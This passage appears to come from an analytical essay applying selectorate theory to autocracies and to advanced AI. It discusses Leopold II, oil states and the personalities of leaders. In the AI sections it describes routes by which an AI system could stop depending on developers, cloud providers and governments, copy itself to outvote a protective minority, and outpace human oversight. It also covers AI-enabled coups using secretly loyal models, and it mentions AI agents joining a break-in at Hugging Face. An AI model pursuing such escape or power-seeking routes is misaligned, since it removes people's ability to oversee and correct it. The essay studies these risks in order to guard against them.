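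*Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), by the political scientist Michael Ross, however, found that democracy had little or no effect on deaths among infants and young children after correcting for problems in earlier studies. One problem was that those studies left out many countries with missing data, including autocracies with good health records. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but the money seemed to benefit mainly people with middle and high incomes. A prime minister who needs the support of half the voters may have little reason to help the poorest tenth.

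Autocracies' official growth figures may also be too high. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of their brightness at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimated that they overstate annual growth by about 35%. If that applied to the 1.78% average for autocratic leaders, their true rate would have been about 1.3%. This is a rough illustration, because the satellite records start only in 1992.

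Democracy therefore seems to raise average income, probably by more than official figures show, but its benefits for the poorest people are much less certain. We can't tell from any of the three studies whether coalition size is the reason.

### Small coalitions that built schools

The theory's hardest cases are in East Asia. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that it predicts every communist state will resemble North Korea, where a small elite rules by repression and most people stay poor. China and Vietnam have the same coalition and selectorate scores as North Korea for nearly all of the period the data cover, yet both grew rapidly and greatly reduced poverty. South Korea and Taiwan also grew quickly under narrow, repressive governments. Between 1950 and 1970 they grew faster than the Philippines, which had a larger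 coalition by the 2003 measure.

Gallagher and Hanson give two explanations for these cases. First, people outside the selectorate can't vote or take part in choosing a leader, but they can revolt. Second, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan faced communist rivals who claimed to rule the same people, and they had few natural resources to rely on. They could not risk a desperate population, so they invested in education and infrastructure while suppressing trade unions and opposition.

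Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the risk of revolution to the theory. But their revised model assumes that a ruler who provides more of one public good, such as schools, roads, free speech or a free press, provides more of them all. This rules out China's choice to provide some and restrict others. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million people. In many of the protests that followed, officials paid the strikers the wages and pensions they were owed and arrested the organisers.

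The second explanation is that the coalition's makeup matters as well as its size. The theory assumes that all supporters want the same things. After 1978, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping and other reformers gradually brought into the coalition provincial officials who stood to gain from markets and foreign investment. The party also began to judge local officials mainly on economic growth and the foreign investment they attracted. The top leadership hardly grew, but more of its supporters benefited from prosperity. Gorbachev, who faced a party bureaucracy that opposed economic reform, failed to build a similar alliance.

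In a 2015 article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson added that the theory's two central concepts may not apply to many autocracies. Where no formal rules decide who takes over, or everyone ignores them, it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or how many supporters a ruler needs.

These cases show that a ruler with a small coalition can still adopt policies that help most people, if the coalition's members profit from those policies or fear a revolt. Both are incentives that don't require the ruler to care about the public. The cases don't refute the claim that larger coalitions are better on average.

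Conversely, a leader who needs a large coalition may still not help people outside it. In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue that the theory's basic assumptions don't clearly imply that such leaders will provide public goods. The prediction also depends on particular modelling choices. Without them, leaders may prefer club goods, which reach every member of the coalition but nobody outside it.

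A change to the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose a ruler needs 500 supporters, who all belong to the same religion, and the ruler can fund schools that admit only children of that religion. If each unit spent on these schools is worth 0.08 to every supporter, the supporters prefer the schools to public goods worth 0.05 to everyone. This holds even if excluding other children saves no money, as long as the schools suit the supporters better. The coalition is too large to bribe, but half the selectorate and everyone outside the selectorate still get nothing.

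### Do supporters fall with their ruler?

A ruler can keep supporters loyal with small rewards only if they have a lot to lose when the ruler falls. But the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that senior figures in many autocracies have less to lose than this assumes. They owe their positions to seniority or competence, or have power of their own, so they can often expect to keep their status under a new leader.

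Under the theory, if each general in a coalition of ten has a 1% chance of a place under the next ruler, the current ruler must pay each of them 10.1 units a year. If the chance is 50%, the payment rises to 18.2. If each general is certain of a place, it rises to 100, which takes the ruler's entire budget. A ruler with independent supporters therefore has much less freedom, but this need not help the public, because the additional money still goes to the ten generals.

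Supporters' security under their present ruler has the opposite effect. The basic model assumes that a ruler knows from the start who is reliable and will never drop them. In practice, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge, a new ruler reshuffles the coalition for some years. If each supporter has a 30% chance of being dropped every year, a place in the coalition is worth much less, and each supporter needs about 37 units a year to resist the challenger's offer of 100, compared with 10 once the reshuffles end.

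A ruler's conduct could therefore get worse over time without any change in character. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk published by Harvard's Growth Lab, reported such a pattern, in which long-serving leaders buy loyalty more cheaply and provide fewer public goods and freedoms. Gilli and Li (2021) cite separate evidence that long-serving dictators find it increasingly hard to carry out sound economic policies, while their countries' institutions decay. They suggest another cause, differences in what members of the selectorate know about the kind of dictator they have.

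Regimes with small coalitions may also be less secure than the theory implies. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) uses the new expert data and reports that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions last longer. An otherwise average regime has about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year if one social group supports it, and less than 4% if ten or more do. If those risks stayed constant, about 35% of regimes with one supporting group would survive ten years, compared with more than 66% of those with ten or more.

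This finding concerns regimes, whereas selectorate theory mostly concerns individual leaders. A democracy can replace its leader every few years and remain the same regime, so the two findings are compatible. But the pattern also holds among autocracies alone, where the leader and the regime more often fall together. A dictator might therefore have reason to keep a broad range of groups content, even at some expense.

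A larger coalition reduced the risk of a popular uprising, but not the risk of a military coup or of the ruler overthrowing the constitution from within. A few officers can remove a ruler who has millions of supporters, so the ruler may give those officers special treatment however large the coalition is.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II ruled two countries at once, in very different ways. In Belgium, a constitutional monarchy where he became king in 1865, he had to work with elected governments. He backed a large programme of public works, laws to protect women and children, and votes for all men. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he depended only on a small hired force. His agents there used slave labour to extract ivory and rubber, and beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas. As many as 10 million people may have died.

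Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use Leopold to separate incentives from character, since the same man behaved differently when he needed different supporters. This is a single case, and the two countries differed in other ways. Leopold may well have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, and few people in Belgium could see what was happening in the Congo. But the contrast does show that his good record in Belgium didn't mean he would treat people well wherever he ruled.

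The researchers conclude that the real Leopold was the one in the Congo, where he was free to choose. This judgement about his character goes beyond their theory. They argue that public-spirited leaders are neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy. The theory assumes that all rulers have the same wish to stay in power and that they behave differently because W and S differ. We can't use it to tell which rulers would have behaved well if they hadn't needed many supporters.

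Evidence from leaders' deaths suggests that individual leaders matter when they face little pressure. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found that leaders had a substantial effect on growth, strongest in autocracies, where leaders' power has fewer limits. Growth sped up after some autocrats died and slowed after others, which a theory based only on coalition size would not predict.

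The earlier example suggests why. A ruler with a coalition of 100 has to spend all 1,000 units on public goods to survive, so a kind ruler and a cruel one would govern in much the same way. With a coalition of ten, either ruler has to pay supporters 101 units in total and can spend the other 899 freely. We can't tell from the theory whether they will build hospitals or palaces.

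## Whose support would a powerful AI system need?

Leopold II's hired force in the Congo was small, but he could not have ruled without it. Every ruler so far has needed at least a few people to carry out orders. AI could change this. An AI system might hold power itself, with whoever keeps it running as its supporters, or a person might rule through AI systems that do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

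### Who could switch the system off?

An AI system starts out needing the support of a broad coalition. The hospital group's buying agent needed its managers, the company that developed its model, the data centre it ran in and a legal system that let it sign contracts. The table lists who could withdraw support from such a system and what would make each one's support unnecessary.

| Supporter | What it could withdraw | When the system would stop needing it |
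|---|---|---|
| Developer | Repairs, updates and permission to run the model | When the system can run and improve copies of itself elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Computers and electricity | When the system controls its own data centres |
| Chip makers | Replacement chips | When it has a large stock or can make its own |
| Customers | Money, data and access to their accounts | When it has another income, or they can't work without it |
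| Governments | Legal permission and protection of its property | When officials depend on it, or it can resist them by force |
| Other AI systems | Work it can't do itself | When it can do the work, or run copies that do |

Once a system can do without one supporter, the next may be easier to replace. Income from customers can pay for data centres, and a government that relies on the system may protect it from its developer.

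Some supporters can also act much faster than others. A cloud company can cut off a system in minutes, but a chip maker can only refuse to sell it more chips. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them. Both companies are very hard to replace. But if a tenth of a system's remaining chips fail each year, 59% of them still work after five years, so TSMC's refusal might take effect too late.

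The number of suppliers can be misleading too. Suppose there are five cloud companies, and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing to serve a system that mistreats people. If the system needs all five, there is a 99% chance that at least one refuses. If it needs only one, it loses its computers only if all five refuse, which has an 8% chance. With ten companies to choose from, that chance falls to 0.6%. In selectorate terms, the system then has a selectorate of ten and a winning coalition of one, and rulers like a large selectorate with a small winning coalition best.

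### A coalition made up of AI systems

As a system stops needing people, it may still need other AI systems. If it needs many of them, it might keep their support by providing shared goods such as electricity, chips and secure networks. People would benefit from a reliable power grid, but not from a data centre built on their farmland. They would be like the children whom the religious schools in the previous section turned away.

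Humans could still gain if some of the AI supporters cared about them or faithfully represented human users. Suppose a ruling system needs the support of at least 60 of 100 AI systems. It can ignore 30 that insist on good treatment for humans, but not 41, because only 59 others are left. A large enough minority can therefore protect people who have no say themselves.

But AI systems, unlike human supporters, can be copied. The ruling system could start three more copies of a compliant supporter, which would give it 62 out of 103, just over 60%. The minority can't protect anyone unless something stops the ruler from creating new members of its own selectorate.

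In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue (2026) is more hopeful about large networks. Inoue sorts three scenarios for very advanced AI the way Aristotle classified governments, by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good.

| Scenario | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system, or its owner, is far ahead of everyone | Philosopher king | Tyranny |
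| A few powerful systems compete | Aristocracy, which Inoue thinks very unlikely | Oligarchy |
| Many AI systems, people and companies need one another | Polity, or rule by the many for the common good | Mob rule |

Inoue considers the last scenario the most promising. Advanced AI systems would want to keep the network stable, because its collapse would threaten their goals. But this protects humans only while they are hard to replace, the same limit that Hendrycks found in reciprocity. Aristotle's classification also counts rulers, but the number of people they need matters more here, because a single ruler who needs everyone's support may treat people better than a hundred rulers who don't.

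### Ruling without soldiers or officials

A human ruler could have an even smaller coalition. In an April 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Tom Davidson discussed new work on how small groups could use AI to seize power. He assumed that AI systems do what their operators tell them, so the danger would remain even if developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, and obedience might make it worse.

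Davidson describes three ways to seize power:

- **Military coup.** Plotters take control of the existing armed forces, perhaps through a hidden weakness in military software.
- **Self-built force.** A group uses AI to develop weapons and industry of its own until it can defeat the state.
- **Removal of checks.** An elected leader gradually dismantles the limits on his or her power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela.

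More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Davidson doubts that democracies can count on this history to continue once their armies rely on AI.

The chance that a coup plot stays secret depends heavily on how many people it needs. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.7%. If AI-controlled weapons reduce the number of people needed to ten, each still with a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does rises to 95%.

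The same applies inside an AI company. Hundreds of people help to develop a leading model, so somebody would probably notice an attempt to make it serve one executive. Davidson expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. An executive could then tell a workforce of obedient AI systems to build a successor that appears to respect the law but is secretly loyal to one person. That successor could pass the loyalty on to every system it helped to build, including those that armies and governments later bought. If the company could run 100 million copies of a system as capable as the best human experts, the executive could assign a million of them to the plot with 1% of the company's computing power.

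*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any plot. States treat their citizens fairly well because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A country with an educated workforce and a motivated army does better against its rivals, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order or quietly fail to carry it out. AI could replace these people simply because it was cheaper or faster, or because a rival state had already adopted it. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

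Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but no longer have much say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems can outbid them for land and energy.

Carvalho takes the argument further with a scenario he presents as unlikely but catastrophic. European elites gave up some of their wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food, but a family with advanced robots might not need such workers. It could convert its car factory to make robots that farm its land and run its house. It would then pay no wages and sell nothing, so the state would have little to tax.

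Protest might not restore the balance. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. This is early evidence that AI can replace some of the cooperation a government would otherwise need, although people still run the systems and make the arrests.

A ruler with AI soldiers and AI workers might not need human supporters, or his subjects' work as the stationary bandit does, but he would still depend on the AI systems. A reader discussing *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI turned out to have its own aims, the ruler would have no other supporters to call on, and the AI would in effect hold power. A careful ruler therefore has a selfish reason to keep some people who can inspect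 the AI and switch it off. But that might mean a few dozen engineers, too few to do much for the public.

### States that live on oil

No state has yet replaced its workers with AI, but some already earn most of their income without taxing many people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual example.

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain why oil could make a ruler more repressive. A ruler who fears a revolt can improve people's lives, or can restrict the press, public meetings and communication to make it harder for them to organise. Such restrictions also make people less productive, which matters less to a ruler funded by oil than to one who taxes their work.

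Suppose a ruler collects 1,000 units of tax a year and has a 20% chance of losing everything to a revolt. Restrictions would lower that chance to 5% but also cut tax revenue by 30%.

| Source of the 1,000 units | Expected income without restrictions | Expected income with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from taxing people, 100 from oil | 800 | 694 |
| 100 from taxing people, 900 from oil | 800 | 922 |

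The ruler gains from restrictions once people supply less than about 53% of the revenue. The calculation would be the same if taxes on AI companies replaced the oil revenue.

Researchers disagree about whether real oil states follow this pattern. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the evidence and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) had objected that most studies compare oil states with countries that differ from them in many other ways. It followed each country over time instead and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy.

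In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800. They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil has been a clear obstacle to becoming a democracy. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries seized control of the profits. Lall (2017) reached the same conclusion using a different method for handling missing data.

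This timing supports the theory, because oil did damage only after rulers began receiving the money. It also suggests that the effect of AI will depend on who receives the profits. If foreign companies keep the profits, a government still has to tax its own people, although it may also have to bargain with the companies.

Oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, so a state run by AI could depend on its people far less than any of them do. But the evidence from oil states is mostly about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Swenson and Schmoll report in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge recent oil discovery in Guyana has not transformed politics there as the theory predicts. An established democracy may therefore survive a new source of income that would have kept a dictator in power.

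People can also lose influence without becoming poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care while allowing their citizens little say in government. Their citizens are closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment.

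The same paper urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would give governments the kind of income the paper warns about. Citizens would be safer if the money went to them directly, under rules the government couldn't easily change.

### When separate checks fail together

Many people and institutions can check a powerful official, and if one fails another may succeed. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this stops working when the official is an AI system far more capable than its overseers.

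Central bankers usually know more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee them, but the politicians can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and choose someone else next time. These checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer questions, and its head may still lose the job. With a vastly superior AI system, all the checks would depend on whether the overseers could tell good performance from bad. The system might also be able to influence the statistics they used to judge it.

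For example, suppose each of three checks has a 70% chance of catching misconduct. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If they all fail in the same cases, because the overseers can't understand what the system is doing, the chance is only 70%, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't help. If the system becomes harder to understand and each check's chance falls to 20%, three independent checks would catch 49% of misconduct, but three that fail together would catch only 20%.

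Rost also considers the Roman dictator, an official the Republic appointed in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A dictator had the power to resist leaving office, but he was not much more capable than other Romans and had to go on living among them. An AI system with a radical advantage might have no such reason to step down.

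An AI system could also gain authority with everyone's consent. If it performs well in one area, legislators may sensibly hand it another, and then another. Each decision could be democratic, but the coalition would gradually lose the officials who used to do the work and could have refused to do it.

Rost's argument is weaker for checks that don't require much understanding. An engineer can cut off a data centre's electricity without knowing how the model inside it reasons. The engineer still needs a reason to do it, and a capable system might find a way around the power cut. Rost accepts that better tools for interpreting AI could restore some accountability.

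### Would ownership, rivals or resistance help?

In an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Rob Wiblin raised the objection that if people own the AI systems, the profits should flow to them, so they could stay rich without working. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created, and that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

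These examples can also be reassuring. By Duvenaud's account, the aristocrats became only slightly poorer, and he accepts that humans might keep receiving a small share of a huge economy. He worries more about what happens once something becomes scarce. If people's income grew tenfold but land became fifty times as expensive, they could afford only a fifth as much of it. Property rights also need someone to enforce them. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, owners would depend on those systems for their rights, so owning property can't replace having a coalition willing to defend it.

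Competition between states used to favour ordinary people, because a government that neglected them had a weaker army and economy. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If machines do the fighting and the work, the same competition favours states that spend less on people. Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protests once millions of unemployed people can protest full time.

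*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that dictators would be secure, because AI can move across borders and hostile states or groups can use it to attack a regime from a distance. But an insecure ruler doesn't necessarily look for more supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model suggests that a ruler with plenty of income from other sources will tighten control instead.

Several AI suppliers might check one another. Rost suggests that systems with different goals could do this. Carvalho expects power to be less concentrated if advanced AI becomes cheap enough for small organisations to run. No company could then force a country to obey by cutting off its AI. But a model that is cheap to run anywhere is also harder to switch off, so the cloud companies in the first table would lose much of their influence over it.

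The suppliers also have to be independent. If three models inherit the same flaw from shared training data, they amount to one check. The suppliers may also have the same owner. In an example from Carvalho, someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion, uses it to buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and uses those to buy 51% of a hundred companies worth $1 billion each. The buyer then controls companies worth a combined $300 billion. Carvalho puts the investment at $90 billion, but that is the value of the buyer's share of the companies, and the buyer spends only $51 billion. He therefore wants competition regulators to look at who controls companies across the whole economy, as well as at each company's market share.

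Institutions can also require human consent. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did, because an elite can't easily win over people before anyone knows who they will be. Laws could require several people to approve any large military operation or any change to a powerful model. But if only the law makes their approval necessary, whoever controls enforcement can ignore a refusal. A refusal is much harder to ignore if the system can't run without keys those people hold.

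In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment describe pressures that reinforce one another but hardly any that push back. People also act on what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause its collapse by withdrawing their money. Soldiers and officials who expect AI to replace them might strike while a strike can still stop the government from working. They would be acting like a declining power that attacks a rival before it grows too strong.

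Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against it. Neither side has measured how strong the resistance or the companies' influence would be. Jedlička's argument is most convincing early in the transition, when a government still needs the people who might resist. It also implies the transition could be violent, which would give rulers another reason to automate their armies.

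### Which routes keep many people in the coalition?

A system that gains power because customers choose it needs the support of many people for as long as those customers can leave. They renew their support each time they pay, and each can stop without waiting for the others. The system needs fewer supporters if a few governments or large companies become its main buyers, or if customers can no longer manage without it. A system that gains power by outcompeting its rivals may need almost no one's support, provided it can buy what it needs from whichever suppliers scrutinize it least.

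When a ruler depends on supporters, it matters whether they are people who can refuse or copies the ruler can make at will. Seizing power usually takes the smallest coalition of any route, and a group that builds its own force may need only its own members. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power are an exception at first, because they need millions of voters to win office. They can do without those voters later, once AI systems can carry out their orders and suppress protests.

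In all of these cases, a coalition is more likely to stay broad if people supply something that the ruler needs continually and can't stockpile, copy or get elsewhere. For example, a data centre could be designed to shut down unless operators in several countries each gave it permission every week to keep running. Any one operator could then stop the AI system, as long as the system couldn't renew the permission itself.

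## Are the people who win power less cooperative than others?

A ruler who needs few supporters can govern more or less as they like, so their character matters more. Many people assume that contests for power favour the ruthless, and this assumption often carries over into forecasts about AI. Psychologists have tested it in people, most carefully in ordinary workplaces.

### Disagreeable students, 14 years later

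Studying people who already have power can mislead, because power may have changed them. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using personality tests that people had taken as students at American universities. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, the researchers asked the former students how much power they had at work.

The tests measured disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Disagreeableness is nearly the opposite of a cooperative disposition, although a quarrelsome person can still be a reliable partner. In the first study, 457 people reported their rank, their influence over decisions and their control over subordinates. The second study followed 214 other people, and 540 of their coworkers rated them too.

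Disagreeable students ended up with about as much power as agreeable ones. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link, disagreeableness had an effect of 0.045 in the first study and 0.020 in the second, both too small to distinguish from zero. Extraversion (being sociable, energetic and assertive) had effects of 0.25 and 0.24. Disagreeableness didn't help even in workplaces that people described as harsh and selfish.

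Earlier research supports the same conclusion. *Personality and leadership* (2002), a meta-analysis of 73 samples, found that leadership correlated at 0.08 with agreeableness and 0.31 with extraversion.

Anderson and colleagues tried to explain their result by looking at four kinds of workplace behaviour in the second study. The table shows how strongly each correlated with power and with the two personality traits.

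| Behaviour at work | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Competent, such as being very good at the job | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less caring and generous, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Extraverts did more of all the behaviors associated with power.

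This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. A manager has more chances to help people than a junior employee, and coworkers who admire someone may rate that person highly on everything.

Selfish people gained power as often as generous ones, so workplaces seem to have been roughly neutral between them. In people, aggression and coldness tend to come together. AI systems might not face the same trade-off, because training could produce a system that is generous to those who rate it and aggressive towards everyone else.

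The former students were also only about 38 on average, so most of them had yet to compete for the very top jobs. A small bias can add up over many promotions. Suppose 10% of junior staff are ruthless, and a ruthless person is 20% more likely than others to win each promotion. After one promotion, 12% of those still in the contest are ruthless, and after eight, 32% are. The bias might instead reverse higher up, where people need more allies. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that Anderson did not think the findings directly settled what happens in electoral politics, but expected disagreeable politicians to have more trouble keeping their alliances.

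### Dominance and prestige

Researchers often distinguish two ways to gain rank: dominance, which means making others afraid, and prestige, which means being so good at something the group values that people defer willingly. In Anderson's second study, aggressive behaviour (a proxy for dominance) and competent behaviour (a proxy for prestige) both correlated positively with power, but the correlation was about twice as strong for competence.

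Prestige depends on other people's choices, so it resembles the route to power in which customers choose an AI system. Prestige rewards usefulness, which isn't the same as a cooperative disposition. For example, a brilliant surgeon can gain great prestige while caring little about patients.

In UBC Magazine's *The “strongmen” who are breaking democracies*, the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke says that economic uncertainty or military conflict can increase support for leaders who dominate others. But the same traits can be a handicap in office. In a study the magazine describes, US senators with "dark" traits, such as callousness and manipulativeness, were often less able to find co-sponsors for their bills.

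Dominant people may also already be dishonest when they gain power. *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. But wanting power doesn't always make people behave selfishly. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* cites earlier work in which people with a strong wish for power kept more money for themselves. In its own experiment, however, arousing this wish could make people more generous, depending on whether others were present. People who want power care about their reputation, which gives them a reason to be generous in public whatever their disposition.

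### Do psychopaths get promoted?

Newspapers have reported that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) checked such claims against 92 samples. Most of this research concerns psychopathic tendencies (a combination of boldness, impulsiveness and meanness) that are too mild for a clinical diagnosis.

People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but they were slightly less effective in the role and moderately less likely to lead by inspiring their followers. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

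The results differed between men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and to get good ratings for effectiveness, while women with the same tendencies gained no such advantage and got worse ratings. So the outcome depended partly on what the people judging them were willing to overlook. Victims of an abusive boss often find another job rather than report the abuse.

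Boldness may explain some of the advantage. Landay and Harms suggest that it helps leaders make difficult decisions when others are afraid, and that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for effectiveness. Organisations that promote people for boldness may also end up with somewhat meaner leaders. There was a similar side effect in the simulated market that charged agents for text, where arithmetic got worse.

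Narcissists are also more likely to become leaders, according to *Narcissism and Leadership*, but their extraversion accounts for this, and they are no more effective than others. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership. People who choose outgoing leaders can therefore end up with more harmful ones. Buyers who favour AI systems that sound confident could make a similar mistake.

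### The personalities of autocrats

Workplaces are a poor guide to who ends up ruling a country. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared 14 politicians whom observers often call autocrats with 143 other candidates in national elections between 2016 and 2019. The 14 included Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump. Election scholars rated each candidate's personality on a scale from 0 to 4.

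| Trait | 14 "autocrats" | 143 other candidates | The 59 of these on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The autocrats also scored lower on agreeableness, at 1.17 against 1.79. These differences are big, and larger than the article reports. The article gives the gap in psychopathy as 0.67 standard deviations, but the formula it uses assumes two groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143, the same test result implies a gap of about 1.2.

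But big differences in ratings are weak evidence about personality. About six experts rated each candidate, with only two questions per trait, and they didn't need to have met the candidate. An expert who knows that Rodrigo Duterte defended extrajudicial killings will probably rate him as callous, so the ratings partly measure the conduct that made people call these politicians autocrats. The experts also leaned somewhat to the left, while all 14 autocrats were on the right. Comparing the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates reduces the gap in psychopathy from 0.90 points to 0.50.

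Nai and Toros included only autocrats who had reached high office, leaving out those who had failed to, such as Marine Le Pen. Their comparison group included both winners and losers. The differences between the groups could therefore reflect what makes someone autocratic, what makes an autocrat successful, or both. All 14 autocrats came to power through elections, so the study provides no evidence about people who seize power by force.

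Nai still holds that dark traits are particularly frequent among authoritarian leaders and populists (*Politicians' dark personalities deepen political divisions*, University of Amsterdam, 2025). *A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians. Half were about the United States, 80% relied on ratings by other people, and only seven involved politicians directly. More studies of the same kind won't settle whether Nai is right. Politicians' own answers can give a different picture, as in a Danish study cited by Nai and Toros, where politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility. However, politicians have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way.

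### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Tom Davidson has described how small groups could seize power using obedient AI systems. In a January 2025 essay, republished by Forethought as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he leaned towards thinking this would be worse than AI systems seizing power for themselves.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and much of ordinary life still does. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch their behaviour far more closely than any society watches its members. He therefore expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

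But the average person doesn't seize power. Davidson expects that someone who does would probably be self-obsessed and have dark traits, and might be vengeful or sadistic. AI systems seem less likely to inflict cruelty for its own sake. He also thinks that an AI system able to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

Davidson raises the main objection himself. An AI takeover would be evidence that the system's training had failed, so we can't assume the system that seizes power is like the average one. The problem is worse if AI values are more uncertain than human ones. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores being better, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 2. If only those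 who score below −2 seize power, the human usurpers average −2.4 and the AI usurpers −2.9. The AI usurpers are worse on average even though AI systems as a whole have better values than people.

Davidson thinks that who seizes power depends less on bad values than on whether an agent respects the law and other people's freedom. Developers might make a system care about people but fail to make it accept the developers' control. In the extreme case where seizing power had nothing to do with an agent's other values, AI usurpers would still average 1 and human ones 0. With these invented numbers, AI usurpers score higher on average once about a third of both human and AI takeovers are of this kind. The comparison therefore depends on how closely good aims and respect for limits go together, which nobody has measured in systems capable of a takeover.

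Training for economic results could also erode kindness. Davidson expected future systems to spend most of their later training on tasks such as programming, where software scores the work. This encourages a system to finish on time and use resources well, but gives it no particular reason to care about anyone. He suggested training programming agents in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and developers would sometimes judge how the agents treated these people. He described AI systems as "really nice and ethical", but he was referring to those of early 2025. Since then, about 700 OpenAI agents have joined in the break-in at Hugging Face, so good manners in conversation are not enough to judge how a system will behave elsewhere.

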